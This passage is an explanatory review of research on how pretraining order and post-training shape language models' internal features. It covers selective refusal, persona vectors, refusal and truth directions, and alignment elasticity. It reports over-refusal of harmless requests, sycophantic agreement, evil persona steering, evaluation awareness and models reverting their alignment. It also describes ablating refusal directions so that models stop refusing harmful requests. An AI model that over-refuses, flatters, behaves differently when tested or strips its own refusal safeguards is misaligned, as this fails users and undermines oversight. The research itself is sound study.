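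The recovery probably depended on the examples of the kept task. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) reports that, of five large language models trained on refusals alone, three were refusing more than 80% of harmless requests by the tenth training step and the other two by the thirtieth. Adding helpful examples restored much of the selectivity, but the models still refused 14% to 23% of harmless requests with the mixtures finally chosen.

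### Which parts of the network do the work?

Bruijns and colleagues used *mean ablation* to find which parts of the network each task relied on. This method replaces one block's output with its average over many inputs, which removes everything specific to the current sequence but keeps the activations at typical values. If accuracy on a task drops, the model needed that block for the task.

When Bruijns and colleagues ablated the second layer's attention in the balanced models, accuracy fell to 51.9% on copy-first and 42.9% on copy-last. In the imbalanced models, it fell to 2.06% on copy-first but stayed at 99.1% on copy-last. They take this as a first sign that balanced models, unlike imbalanced ones, use a shared circuit for both tasks.

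The imbalanced models seem to copy the last letter by default and use the second layer's attention to copy the first letter instead. Each string is a random draw from 50 symbols, so its first and last letters match 2% of the time. A model that always copied the last letter would therefore score 100% on copy-last and 2% on copy-first, and the ablated imbalanced models scored almost exactly that. The balanced models' scores are roughly what one would expect if they still copied a letter from one end but ignored which end the examples called for.

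Ablation tests whether a part is necessary. To test whether it is sufficient, researchers use *activation patching*, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that if a model fails on an altered input, and restoring one activation from the original input repairs its behaviour, that activation is sufficient for the repair.

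Here the original, or clean, input might be a copy-last sequence. Bruijns and colleagues made a corrupt version by changing the four example answers to first letters and leaving all five strings alone. The model then followed the new examples, and its accuracy on the original answer fell from at least 98% to 4% or less. They ran the corrupt version again, overwrote one activation with its value from the clean run, and calculated how much of the lost accuracy came back:

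$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{patched}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{corrupt}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{clean}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{corrupt}}}.$$

An attention block uses *keys* to determine which earlier tokens it reads from and *values* to determine what it takes from them. The table gives the average recovery from restoring the second layer's keys, values, or MLP input.

| Restored activation | Imbalanced, copy-first | Imbalanced, copy-last | Balanced, copy-first | Balanced, copy-last |
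|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keys | 81% | 39% | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| Values | 20% | 19% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Keys and values | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| MLP input | 55% | 89% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

In the balanced models, the choice between the tasks depends almost entirely on which positions the second layer attends to. In the imbalanced models, copy-first goes mainly through the keys and copy-last mainly through the MLP, but each task can also partly use the other's route. The two tasks' circuits are therefore more separate than in the balanced models, but they still overlap. The imbalanced models also varied widely, with standard deviations of 21 to 37 percentage points for the keys and the MLP input.

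*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, points out that patching also has weaknesses, since a restored activation may not fit the corrupted context around it and several circuits may produce the same behaviour. It recommends combining patching with ablation, as Bruijns and colleagues did. Their two methods disagree in one place. The imbalanced models can do copy-last when second-layer attention is ablated, yet patching that layer's attention keys and values back in is enough to restore copy-last. Bruijns and colleagues explain that the attention block can do the task but isn't needed for it, because the first layer has already passed the last letter to the MLP.

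### A distinction in use but hard to read

Bruijns and colleagues also trained linear probes to identify a sequence's task from the activations at the final colon. The probes did well only on the later layers of imbalanced models. At the end of the network, the activations for the two tasks had a cosine similarity near 0 in imbalanced models and near 1 in balanced ones. The similarity in the balanced models gradually fell during refusal training.

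This happened even though these balanced models must have been using the distinction, since they did both tasks with at least 90% accuracy. The patching results suggest an explanation. If the distinction only affects which positions the model attends to, the final position may receive little more than the chosen letter, and a j looks the same whichever task it came from. To refuse one task, the model needs a signal at that position that marks the task. The imbalanced models already had such a signal, while the balanced models had to develop one during fine-tuning. A model can therefore use a distinction in one place even though it is hard to read at the place where a new behaviour needs it.

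To find the source of the refusals in the fine-tuned models, Bruijns and colleagues then patched activations from a sequence that a model refused into a run on the matching sequence from the kept task. In balanced models, patching the second layer's keys was enough to cause refusals, and patching the MLP input did nothing. In imbalanced models, the keys, the values and the MLP all contributed. Fine-tuning had built refusal into the parts that already did the copying, although it could have changed only the readout. This fits the bias towards reuse that Anguita and colleagues derived for much simpler networks.

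To test whether models with separate circuits refuse more selectively, Bruijns and colleagues trained many more models with different learning rates, batch sizes, widths and other settings. They scored how specialised each model's parts were by ablating each part and measuring the effect on the two tasks. In two-layer networks, the correlation between specialisation and the peak rate of over-refusal was $-0.70$. In four-layer networks it was only $-0.21$, so specialisation accounted for about 4% of the variation in that rate.

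Both figures pool balanced and imbalanced models, so some of the correlation could arise because the curriculum affects specialisation and over-refusal separately. The balanced models that happened to develop specialised parts are more informative, and they did over-refuse less. But the result for four layers was weak, so we should be cautious about extending it to much deeper networks. The link may weaken with depth, or ablating whole blocks may be too coarse to find the circuits in a deeper network.

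### Order or amount?

The two curricula differed in task proportions as well as order. Over the full schedule, about 67% of the imbalanced models' sequences were copy-last, against 50% for the balanced models. Extra practice at copy-last can't easily explain the results, because the imbalanced models refused selectively even when copy-last was the task to refuse and copy-first, which they had practised less, was the one to keep. Bruijns and colleagues also ran the curriculum with copy-first dominant at the start. All 30 of those models learned both tasks and showed similarly little spillover.

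In another variant, 15% of the sequences came from one task and 85% from the other throughout training. All five models trained on each such mixture learned both tasks, although more slowly, and they over-refused less than balanced models. So mixing two tasks doesn't in itself make fine-tuning less selective. Bruijns and colleagues regard a constant uneven mixture as an implicit curriculum, because the model still learns one task before the other. In their view, fine-tuning becomes less selective when the model learns both tasks at once. They did not run a version of the copying experiment with equal totals and a different order, so the experiment can't fully separate the two explanations.

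The results for constant mixtures, if they generalize, are mildly encouraging for the chemistry developer. Ordinary web text probably contains far more advice on storing cleaning products than instructions for making toxic gas from them. A model trained on this text in random order might therefore learn about storage well before it learns how to make the gas, even if no one designs a curriculum.

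Excluding the 78 failed models was reasonable, since a model that can't tell two tasks apart can't refuse just one of them, but it may also have introduced error. The 22 remaining models may be unusual. They were slow to learn to tell the tasks apart, so they may have had less practice at it before refusal training began, which could have made them easier to disturb. The difference in over-refusal broadly held across the other training settings, so it is less likely to be due to which models were kept.

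### Sentences that follow or break rules

The second experiment kept the totals equal. Bruijns and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on artificial profiles such as "This person is named Bob, lives in Paris, speaks French...". Five rules determined which combinations were allowed. One rule required anyone named Alice to be a builder, but a higher-priority rule required anyone with a pet crane to be a doctor, so an Alice with a crane had to be a doctor. The researchers use "aligned" to mean only that a sentence satisfies every rule that applies to it.

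In the balanced curriculum, 40% of the training sentences broke a rule at every stage. In the imbalanced one, the share rose from 5% to 80%, also averaging 40%. All the models were then fine-tuned only on rule-following sentences.

After fine-tuning, both groups of models almost never broke a rule when they wrote freely. Bruijns and colleagues also tested them on prompts that triggered one rule and stopped just before the word it governed, such as "This person is named Alice and works as a". On these prompts, the balanced models gave significantly more probability to completions that broke the rule. The gap persisted when the researchers increased the number of rules to as many as 40.

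The most informative control reversed the imbalanced curriculum, so that rule-breaking sentences made up 80% of the data at first and 5% at the end. At the end of pretraining, these models broke the rules less often than the imbalanced ones, as one would expect from their recent data. After fine-tuning, they broke the rules more often than the imbalanced models, and as often as models that had seen 80% rule-breaking sentences throughout. The imbalanced models broke them about as often as models that had seen only 5% throughout. In this setting, neither cleaner data later in pretraining nor fine-tuning removed the effect of the early data, and testing the models just before fine-tuning would have given the wrong ranking of their performance afterward.

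Bruijns and colleagues traced the difference to the first layer, whose attention weights settled earliest in training. In that layer of imbalanced models, the position that had to produce the governed word attended more strongly to the word that triggered the rule. Cutting this link increased rule-breaking more in imbalanced models than in balanced ones. Cutting it in later layers had less effect. Their explanation is that early data has the most influence on the first layer, so models that begin with mostly rule-following sentences learn there to check whether a rule applies.

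This experiment is better evidence about order than the copying tasks are, but weaker evidence about selectivity. The fine-tuning data contained only rule-following sentences, with no similar behaviour that the model was supposed to leave alone, so the experiment measures how thoroughly the model learns the rule during fine-tuning. The circuits also differ, in that the copying models divided two tasks between two parts, while these models concentrated one task in a single layer.

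### Does the order of data matter in large models?

Bruijns and colleagues leave open whether any of this happens in large models, which learn many tasks at once. They point to *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which followed 91 simple tasks through the pretraining of models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. The models learned the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 between pairs of models. They learned copying first and multistep arithmetic late. Tasks with similar internal representations also tended to improve along similar curves.

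This is what we would expect if learning two tasks together led a model to represent them together. But sharing components could instead be the cause, since two tasks that need the same components will improve at the same time. Liu and colleagues didn't change the order of the data or fine-tune the models, so we can't tell from their results which explanation is right. Models trained on quite different data, some of it mostly code, also learned tasks in a similar order, so developers may have limited power to change that order.

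Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) test the effect of order more directly in *Similar Models Learn Differently*. They continued pretraining two copies of a partly trained one-billion-parameter model on the same two blocks of text, in opposite orders. One block contained filtered web pages, and the other contained safety text, made up of harmful scenarios with critiques of unsafe replies. Both copies then went through the same supervised fine-tuning, which taught them to refuse harmful requests, and the same DPO training for general helpfulness. The DPO training lowered refusal rates across three benchmarks by an average of 21 percentage points for the copy trained on the safety text last, and 36 points for the copy trained on it first.

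So order can matter in a real language model, but here the later data had the larger effect, whereas in the rule-following sentences the early data did. The two experiments also measure different things. Lu and colleagues measured how much refusal survived, and the refusal that survived was not very selective. In their main comparison, a model that finished on safety text also refused more harmless requests than one that finished on ordinary web text, but this did not happen when they repeated the comparison on a second model family. The benefit also shrank as safety text became a smaller share of training. The same 500 million tokens of safety text preserved about 9 points of refusal after 49 billion tokens of pretraining, but only about half a point after 4 trillion.

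Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, found more support for starting early. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and introduced safety data at the start of pretraining, after 20% of it or after 60%. The earlier the safety data arrived, the better a linear probe could separate safe from harmful text, and the models that got it early were slightly less likely to refuse harmless requests. One would expect both results from the copying experiment. However, as Sam and colleagues acknowledge, models that started earlier also saw more safety data in total, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of timing.

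Even if ordering pretraining data improves selectivity, it could make a model less capable. *Generative Curriculum Learning* (Maini, 2026) compared standard ways of ordering pretraining data and found that one method raised performance by 6 percentage points on one corpus and lowered it by the same amount on another. Only random order was reliable across corpora. Ordering worked better when Maini first planned the stages and then generated data for each, which improved mathematics scores by 3 to 6 points over the same data in random order. A developer who wanted a model to learn about storing chemicals before it learns about making them might therefore do better to write text for each stage than to rearrange an existing corpus.

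## Which internal features survive post-training?

The experiments on small networks suggest that fine-tuning mostly builds on features from pretraining. Researchers can check this in a large model by looking for the same feature before and after post-training. If a base model's direction for some property still works in the assistant made from it, a developer can study the property before post-training and expect the results to hold afterward. Directions for truth and for several character traits carry over, but the direction for refusal mostly doesn't.

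### Comparing two checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights from one point in training. To compare a feature in two checkpoints, researchers can find its direction in each and compute the cosine between the two directions. They can also fit a probe to one checkpoint's activations and apply it unchanged to the other's, a test called probe transfer. Or they can steer the later checkpoint with a direction from the earlier one.

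Cosines need a baseline, as probe scores do. In 4,096 dimensions, the width of Llama-3-8B, two random directions nearly always have a cosine within 0.05 of zero, so 0.3 is far above chance. The two directions must also be expressed in the same coordinates. Post-training starts from the base model's weights, so the axes should roughly keep their meaning, but their scales can drift. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) handles this by dividing both models' activations by the base model's standard deviations.

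The choice of layer can matter even more. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) compared directions for analogy in base models and their instruction-tuned versions. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the best match between any two layers had a cosine of 0.94 to 0.97. When both directions came from the layer that worked best in the tuned model, the cosine was only 0.17 to 0.46. A low cosine at one layer may therefore mean the feature has moved to a different layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, even the best match was only 0.30.

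Probe transfer and steering can succeed even when the cosine similarity between the old and new directions is modest. A probe transfers if the old direction still puts most texts on the right side of a threshold, and steering works if the later layers respond to that direction.

### Character traits through pretraining

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf et al., 2026) follows persona vectors, which are feature directions for character traits, through the pretraining of the open model OLMo-3-7B. It covers evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour at 17 published intermediate checkpoints, from 4.2 billion to 6.1 trillion tokens of training.

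Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers described a character named Alex, who was malicious in one version and kind in the other. Each checkpoint continued sentences such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside". Another language model scored the continuations from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers kept those that passed 50 on both. The persona vector is the average activation over the malicious continuations minus the average over the kind ones. For most traits, the researchers steered a checkpoint by adding this vector at one layer, scaled to half the typical length of that layer's activations.

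The method produced working vectors after 0.22% of training, or about 13 billion tokens. The vectors may have formed sooner, but the method couldn't find them because earlier checkpoints couldn't write coherent text in character. At 21 billion tokens, the unsteered model wrote that Alex would deal with business competitors by producing things nobody else could. With the evil vector added, it wrote that the only way to get rid of the competitors was to kill them.

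The traits developed at different times. The evil vector reached full strength almost at once, while the humour vector barely worked by the end of pretraining. How well a checkpoint played a character didn't predict how well its vector steered. As controls, Moskvoretskii and colleagues tried random vectors of the same length and vectors built from the same texts with shuffled labels. The real vectors had 3 to 10 times the effect of these controls.

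Vectors from pretraining could also steer the post-trained versions of OLMo-3-7B. Even vectors from very early in pretraining worked, and later ones worked better. This fits the persona selection model, a proposal that post-training selects one of many characters a model learned in pretraining.

Post-training did change how strongly the models responded. SFT reduced the effect only for impoliteness, perhaps because its example replies are polite. The effects for evil and sycophancy fell during DPO. RL with verifiable rewards, which grades answers by checks such as unit tests, lowered them only slightly more. The drop during DPO also appeared with vectors taken from the post-trained models, so outdated vectors were not the only cause. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar finding that DPO left the toxic vectors in place and taught the model to bypass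 them.

The results partly held up in a second model, Apertus-8B. Vectors for all four traits already existed at its earliest public checkpoint, 1.4% of the way through training. Early vectors for impoliteness and sycophancy also steered the post-trained model. But for evil, the trait that matters most for safety, only vectors from late in pretraining carried over. Evil vectors from before 13 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the post-trained model.

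### How can a vector at a cosine of 0.3 still steer?

In OLMo-3-7B, the earliest persona vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the vectors at the end of pretraining. The similarity then rose steadily, with most of the change coming early. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that the same direction persists while pretraining refines it, but at a cosine of 0.3, or about 73 degrees, most of the early vector is orthogonal to the final one.

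One explanation is that 0.3 is enough. If $v$ is the final direction and $v_0$ the early one, both of length 1, then

$$v_0 = 0.3\,v + 0.95\,u,$$

where $u$ is perpendicular to $v$. Adding $v_0$ at half the typical length of the activations moves them by 15% of that length along $v$. A random vector of the same size would rarely move them by more than 2%. So the early vector could steer through its small overlap with the final one, while the rest of it did little.

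Alternatively, $u$ may produce the same behaviour in a different way. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted three evil vectors from the final base model, one each from dialogues, short stories and descriptions of Alex. The vectors' pairwise cosine similarities were all below 0.5, yet each one raised evil scores by an average of 10 to 13 points from a baseline of about 2. They also produced different kinds of evil. For example, text steered with the dialogue vector contained more harm in the name of an ideal and very little sadism.

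*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) found that even less similar vectors can steer comparably well. It built some vectors by subtracting average activations and others by optimising them directly for the desired behaviour, and the cosines between the two kinds were at most 0.04 in absolute value.

Successful steering therefore shows that a model still responds to an old direction, but not that the model's own feature lies along it. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could remove the component of the early vector that lies along the final one and steer with the remainder. If the remainder still produced evil text, the overlap between the two vectors would not be the reason.

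The low cosine is also weak evidence that the feature moved. If changing the prompts at a single checkpoint can bring the cosine below 0.5, some of the gap between early and late vectors may come from differences in the text the checkpoints generated. For example, sadism became more common in the evil continuations as pretraining went on. Early checkpoints also produced fewer usable continuations, so their averages are noisier, which lowers the cosine even if the feature hasn't moved.

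### Knowledge and truth

Du and colleagues compared base models with SFT-only versions and fully post-trained *instruct* versions, mainly using Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

One study used activation patching to find where the models store facts, using pairs of statements such as "The city of Seattle is in France" and "The city of Paris is in France". It replaced activations from the false statement, one at a time, with those from the true statement and measured how far the answer moved towards "TRUE". The resulting maps of important positions were nearly identical before and after post-training, with correlations of at least 0.979 in the Llama models. But the study set every value below the midpoint of the range to zero, so the maps would miss small changes.

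Activations patched from the base model into the post-trained model almost always worked, but those patched in the other direction often failed. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training keeps the old representations of facts and adds new ones.

Each model's truth direction was its average activation on true statements minus its average on false ones. The directions from the base, SFT and instruct models had high cosine similarity with one another. Each direction then served as a probe, fitted on five sets of statements and tested on a sixth. On statements about cities, the base model's probe scored 95.9% on the instruct model's activations, compared with 94.7% for the instruct model's own probe. The two probes scored within 4 percentage points of each other on all six sets. The base direction was also about as good as the instruct direction at switching the instruct model's answers between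 "TRUE" and "FALSE".

This may be partly due to the prompt, which used four worked examples to instruct every model to label statements as true or false. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that truth directions from prompts with such instructions closely resembled each other, but mostly had low cosine similarity with directions from statements presented alone. So Du and colleagues may have found a direction specific to the labeling task, which could survive post-training even if the model's handling of truth in ordinary conversation changed.

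### Refusal

Du and colleagues built refusal directions by comparing activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and choosing the layer and token position that worked best for steering. The base model's direction had very low cosine similarity to the post-trained models' directions. They then removed a direction from a model's activations to see whether the model would stop refusing harmful requests, or added it to see whether the model would start refusing harmless ones.

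| Llama-3.1-8B model tested | Source of the direction | Harmful requests refused after removing it | Harmless requests refused after adding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | No steering | 98% | 0% |
| Instruct | Instruct | 1% | 100% |
| Instruct | SFT | 36% | 98% |
| Instruct | Base | 95% | 8% |
| SFT | No steering | 99% | 1% |
| SFT | SFT | 79% | 100% |
| SFT | Base | 99% | 85% |

The base direction had almost no effect on the instruct model. Adding it to the SFT model caused refusals of 85% of harmless requests, but removing it left refusals of harmful requests at 99%, so the direction was enough to cause refusal but not necessary for it.

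In the base model, adding the direction raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 59%, so the model could already refuse. But it refused only 21% of harmful requests without steering, and removing the direction lowered this only to 17%. A base model may separate harmful from harmless requests without a strong tendency to refuse the harmful ones. Moskvoretskii and colleagues cite evidence that models encode harmfulness and refusal along different directions. So the chemistry developer's base model may distinguish dangerous from safe questions despite the poor transfer, which may only show that post-training creates most of the link between that distinction and refusing.

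Refusal directions transferred better from post-trained models to base models than the other way around. Base refusal directions also transferred poorly for Qwen-1.5-0.5B and Gemma-2-9B. Du and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I can't", which would miss refusals worded differently.

### Confidence, evaluation and emotion

Post-trained models are often more confident in their answers than base models. Du and colleagues tested whether this comes from *entropy neurons*, which make a model's predictions more or less certain without changing which token ranks first. They used neuron weights to identify the ten strongest candidates in each model's last layer. The lists from before and after post-training overlapped heavily, and the shared neurons had similar weights, so Du and colleagues conclude that these neurons don't explain the change in confidence.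 However, they didn't compare how strongly the neurons fire, which could change even if the neurons' own weights stay the same.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tracked a direction that indicates whether a model is being tested. In OLMo models, the directions after SFT, after DPO and in the final reasoning model had cosines of at least 0.998 with one another. Their cosine with the base model's direction was 0.72 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.83 in the 32-billion one, so nearly all of the change in this direction happened during SFT. Evil and sycophancy fell mainly at DPO, so if persona vectors also change mostly during SFT, the stage that changes a direction most may not be the one that changes behaviour most.

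*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found that the attention heads that make a model agree with a user's wrong answer already have this effect in base Llama-3.1-8B. The test had to avoid "I" and "you" because a model learns only in post-training that "I" refers to the user and "you" refers to the model.

Emotion features also seem to come from pretraining. For *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) wrote 96 short scenes that imply an emotion without naming it, such as a table set for two beside a photograph and an urn. In both the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models, probes separated these scenes from neutral ones almost perfectly. Identifying which of eight emotions a scene implied was harder, but tuning again made little difference. In Llama-3-8B, the probes scored 0.988 on the base model and 0.981 on the tuned one, where 1 is perfect.

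Keeman also argues that tuning reorganises these features. Activations grouped mainly by whether a text contained emotion words in base Llama-3-8B, and mainly by emotion in the tuned version. But Gemma-2-9B changed in the opposite way, and the smallest Llama model grouped texts by wording both before and after tuning. The grouping was weak in every model, so the evidence that features survive tuning is much stronger than the evidence that tuning reorganises them.

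### Why total dimensionality says little about one distinction

Other researchers measure how much of the activation space a model uses, without looking for any particular feature. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, used a measure called RankMe. If $p_i$ is the share of the variance along the $i$th principal direction, then

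$$\text{RankMe} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

Like the participation ratio, it equals $n$ when $n$ directions share the variance evenly.

In the OLMo and Pythia families, pretraining went through three phases. RankMe first collapsed while the models wrote repetitive text. It then rose two- to threefold as the models' predictions came to match short word sequences in the training data. Finally, it fell as variance became concentrated in fewer directions. Most of the improvement on factual questions came during this last phase. Li, Agrawal and colleagues reproduced the phases in a small linear model, but only when some tokens were much more common than others and the model had fewer dimensions than tokens.

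They also followed a version of Llama-3.1-8B through post-training. RankMe rose during SFT and DPO and fell during RL with verifiable rewards. After RL, the model solved more competition maths problems than before with 16 attempts at each, but fewer with 256, which suggests that its answers had become less varied.

RankMe can't show that SFT adds distinctions and RL removes them, because it depends only on how much variance the directions have, not on what they encode. Suppose a model spreads its variance evenly over 1,000 directions, one of which separates dangerous from safe chemistry questions. RankMe would stay at 1,000 if training replaced that direction with one for rhyme, and would fall by 0.1% if training removed it without replacing it.

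A distinction can also be useful even if it accounts for little of the variance in a model's representations. When Li, Agrawal and colleagues removed the ten highest-variance directions from OLMo-2-7B's representations, its accuracy on a science quiz went from 97.0% to 96.6%. When they kept only those ten, accuracy fell to 15.5%.

### Drifting back towards pretraining

If post-training leaves most old features in place, further training may be able to bring old behaviour back. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls this tendency to revert elasticity, and measures it by treating a language model as a compressor. A token that the model gives probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits to encode, so a model that predicts a dataset better can compress it more.

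Suppose a model has learned a pretraining dataset and a much smaller alignment dataset, and a developer adds a little new data. Let $\gamma_{\text{pre}}$ and $\gamma_{\text{align}}$ measure how badly the model compresses each of the original datasets, and let $l$ be the amount of new data relative to the alignment data. Ji and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions,

$$\frac{d\gamma_{\text{align}}}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_{\text{pre}}}{dl}\right), \qquad k = \frac{|D_{\text{pre}}|}{|D_{\text{align}}|}.$$

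The symbol $\Theta$ means "equal up to a constant factor". If the pretraining dataset is 10,000 times larger than the alignment dataset, the model loses its fit to the alignment data roughly 10,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring more.

The theorem's main acknowledged limitation is that it relies on an assumed distribution of the data. It also pools all the data, so it doesn't account for the order of training, which made a difference in experiments by Lu and colleagues.

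Ji and colleagues tested for resistance to alignment by saving models at three points during SFT and training each to imitate the others' replies. Imitating an earlier model gave a lower loss than imitating a later one in all 27 comparisons, but sometimes only barely (0.1719 against 0.1721). The two runs in each comparison also used different text, which could affect the loss.

In one experiment, researchers trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe replies, then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe replies were safer at first, but they lost that safety faster during the unsafe training and ended up less safe. The drop was steep at first and then levelled off. The researchers found the same pattern with positive and negative film reviews. The initial drop was faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

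A later study, *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026), agrees that behaviour rebounds but disputes the cause. Each step of SFT makes the model's current predictions less likely and the training text more likely. If a model's safe replies are all alike, lowering their probability removes a lot of its safety at once. On this account, the rebound depends on the model's current predictions and can go in either direction. In the paper's experiments, a few steps of harmless training undid most of the bad behaviour that a model had learned from harmful examples. Models that had learned safety from replies with a fixed template also lost it faster than models that had learned from varied replies.

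Huang and colleagues also trained models towards a behaviour, reversed the training until the behaviour returned to its starting level, and then repeated the original training. Models whose first round was longer relearned the behaviour faster. All the models had returned to about the same behaviour before the repeat, so a pull towards pretraining doesn't explain the difference. Something from the first round must have remained inside them. These experiments used only SFT on models of up to 8 billion parameters, and Huang and colleagues could not measure the proposed forces directly.

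*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the elasticity account to individual training examples. It attributes most of the reversion to examples that differ greatly from the aligned model's predictions, so a developer might preserve more alignment by leaving those examples out.

### A surviving feature may not be the one in use

Suppose the chemistry developer finds a direction in the base model that separates dangerous from safe questions, and a probe using that direction also works in the finished assistant. The assistant's refusals might still depend on something else. When Du and colleagues removed the SFT model's own refusal direction, the model still refused 79% of harmful requests. Either they had estimated the direction badly or the model had another way to refuse.

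The developer could remove the surviving direction from the assistant's activations and see whether the assistant still refuses dangerous questions. If it does, post-training may have added another feature that leads to refusal, or strengthened one that the developer hadn't noticed in the base model. Finding that feature would take a broader search, for instance with crosscoders, which learn a shared set of features for two models. Cosine similarity, probe transfer and steering can't find it, because they all start from a known direction.

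## How much does post-training add to what pretraining learned?

A model can keep nearly all its old features through post-training and still learn something new. Researchers have studied how much it learns by measuring how little information it takes to adapt a base model, counting the features that appear only after post-training, and checking whether post-trained models solve problems that their base models can't. Post-training seems to add very little information compared with pretraining, but even a small addition could determine how a model treats two similar requests.

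### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model on only 1,000 examples and got an assistant that followed instructions well. They proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model's knowledge and abilities are "learned almost entirely during pre-training", while alignment teaches it which of the formats it already knows to use with people. The next year, Lin and colleagues reported that a carefully written prompt could make a base model follow instructions without further training.

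Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) objected that if the knowledge were already there, a few examples should be enough to reach the best possible score. On many tasks, performance instead kept rising as the model trained on more data, so they concluded that the hypothesis was incomplete.

The two sides were partly arguing about words, since nobody had precisely defined "knowledge" or "format". Suppose a base model solves 20% of a set of maths problems, but 70% when given a few worked examples. One could say that the model already had the knowledge to solve the additional problems, or that it learned how from the examples.

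### Measuring the addition in bits

Vergara-Browne and colleagues replaced these words with a measurable quantity. They define a task $T$ as a distribution of inputs, such as school maths problems, together with a rule for scoring answers. The task's complexity at a score $\delta$ is the length of the shortest program that reaches this score:

$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P) \geq \delta\}.$$

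A program that solved 90% of school maths problems by itself would presumably be very long, because it would have to understand English and plan a solution. If the program can use a language model with weights $\theta$, it may need little more than a prompt. The conditional complexity $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$ is the length of the shortest program that has this help. The information that the model holds about the task is the difference,

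$$I(T_\delta;\theta) = C(T_\delta) - C(T_\delta \mid \theta).$$

In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis says that many tasks are complex on their own but become simple given a pretrained model.

No algorithm can find the shortest program in general, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built many programs and used their lengths as upper bounds on the shortest length. Each program was a Python script plus whatever it loaded, which could be a prompt, examples for fine-tuning the model when the script ran, or add-on weights. Standard software libraries didn't count towards the length. The researchers compressed prompts and examples with the language model itself, so text that the model predicts well takes few bits.

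| Base model | Task | Score reached | Length of program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-32B | School maths | 72.2% | 545 bytes |
| Olmo3-32B | School maths | 78.4% | about 151 kilobytes |
| Olmo3-7B | School maths | 67.6% | about 625 kilobytes |
| Olmo3-7B | Following instructions | 68.5% | about 3 megabytes |
| SmolLM3-3B | School maths | 58.4% | about 6.2 gigabytes |

Without any adaptation, the three base models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the maths problems. A 545-byte program raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2%. At least 354 of those bytes were script, so all the program's information about the task fitted into less than 200 bytes. Gaining the next 6 percentage points took a program about 275 times as long.

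This largely answers Raghavendra and colleagues. A few examples can bring out most of a model's performance on a task, but the remaining gains need much more data, so whether adaptation looks superficial depends on the target score.

But under the new definition, no single result would refute the hypothesis, because Vergara-Browne and colleagues don't say how short a program must be, or how high it must score, for adaptation to count as superficial. They instead report the whole trade-off between length and score, which is more informative than a yes-or-no answer.

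Post-trained versions of the two smaller models scored higher on the same measurements (82.8% in maths for SmolLM3), and programs longer than about a kilobyte hardly improved their scores. On this measure, pretraining makes a good score possible, and post-training shortens the program needed to reach it. The drop in length may partly reflect practice, since the post-training data for both models included the training sets of these two tests.

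An upper bound can also be far too high. The 6.2-gigabyte program for SmolLM3 is about as large as the model itself, which has three billion 16-bit weights. The program presumably contains a complete set of new weights, and a much shorter program may exist. A long program is therefore poor evidence that a base model lacks something.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that retraining a model's output layer produced programs that were longer and less accurate than the alternatives. This counts against the test used by Chen and colleagues (2025), who counted knowledge as superficial only if a developer could bring it out by retraining that layer. By that test, maths reasoning was not superficial. Much like a probe at the end of the network, an output layer can use only what is linearly readable there, whereas a prompt can change what the earlier layers compute. A distinction that a probe misses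 might therefore still be easy to bring out.

### A good average can hide an expensive distinction

A score is an average over inputs, so it can be high even if the model fails completely on a rare kind of input. Suppose 1% of the questions sent to the chemistry developer's assistant are safe but resemble dangerous ones. An assistant that refused all of these and handled everything else correctly would score 99%. A short program might reach that score, but we couldn't infer from its length how much longer a program would need to be to handle the last 1% correctly.

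To measure how long a program this distinction requires, the developer could define a separate task made up only of dangerous questions and their safe look-alikes, in equal numbers. Refusing everything would score 50% on this task. The measurement is the length of the program needed to raise the score from 50% to, say, 95%.

On this task, the three possible positions of a distinction can be described in terms of program length. If the distinction is absent from the base model, having the model barely shortens the program. If it is present but hard to act on, the model shortens the program a lot, but the program is still long. If it is present but unused, a short prompt is enough, even though the model does badly without one. The first case is the hardest to establish in practice because we would need to know how long the program would be without any model, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues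 say they can't estimate.

They measured only maths, translation and following instructions, which are all broad skills, so their results are compatible with a model needing little post-training on average but a lot to learn one fine distinction.

### Post-training as the choice of a character

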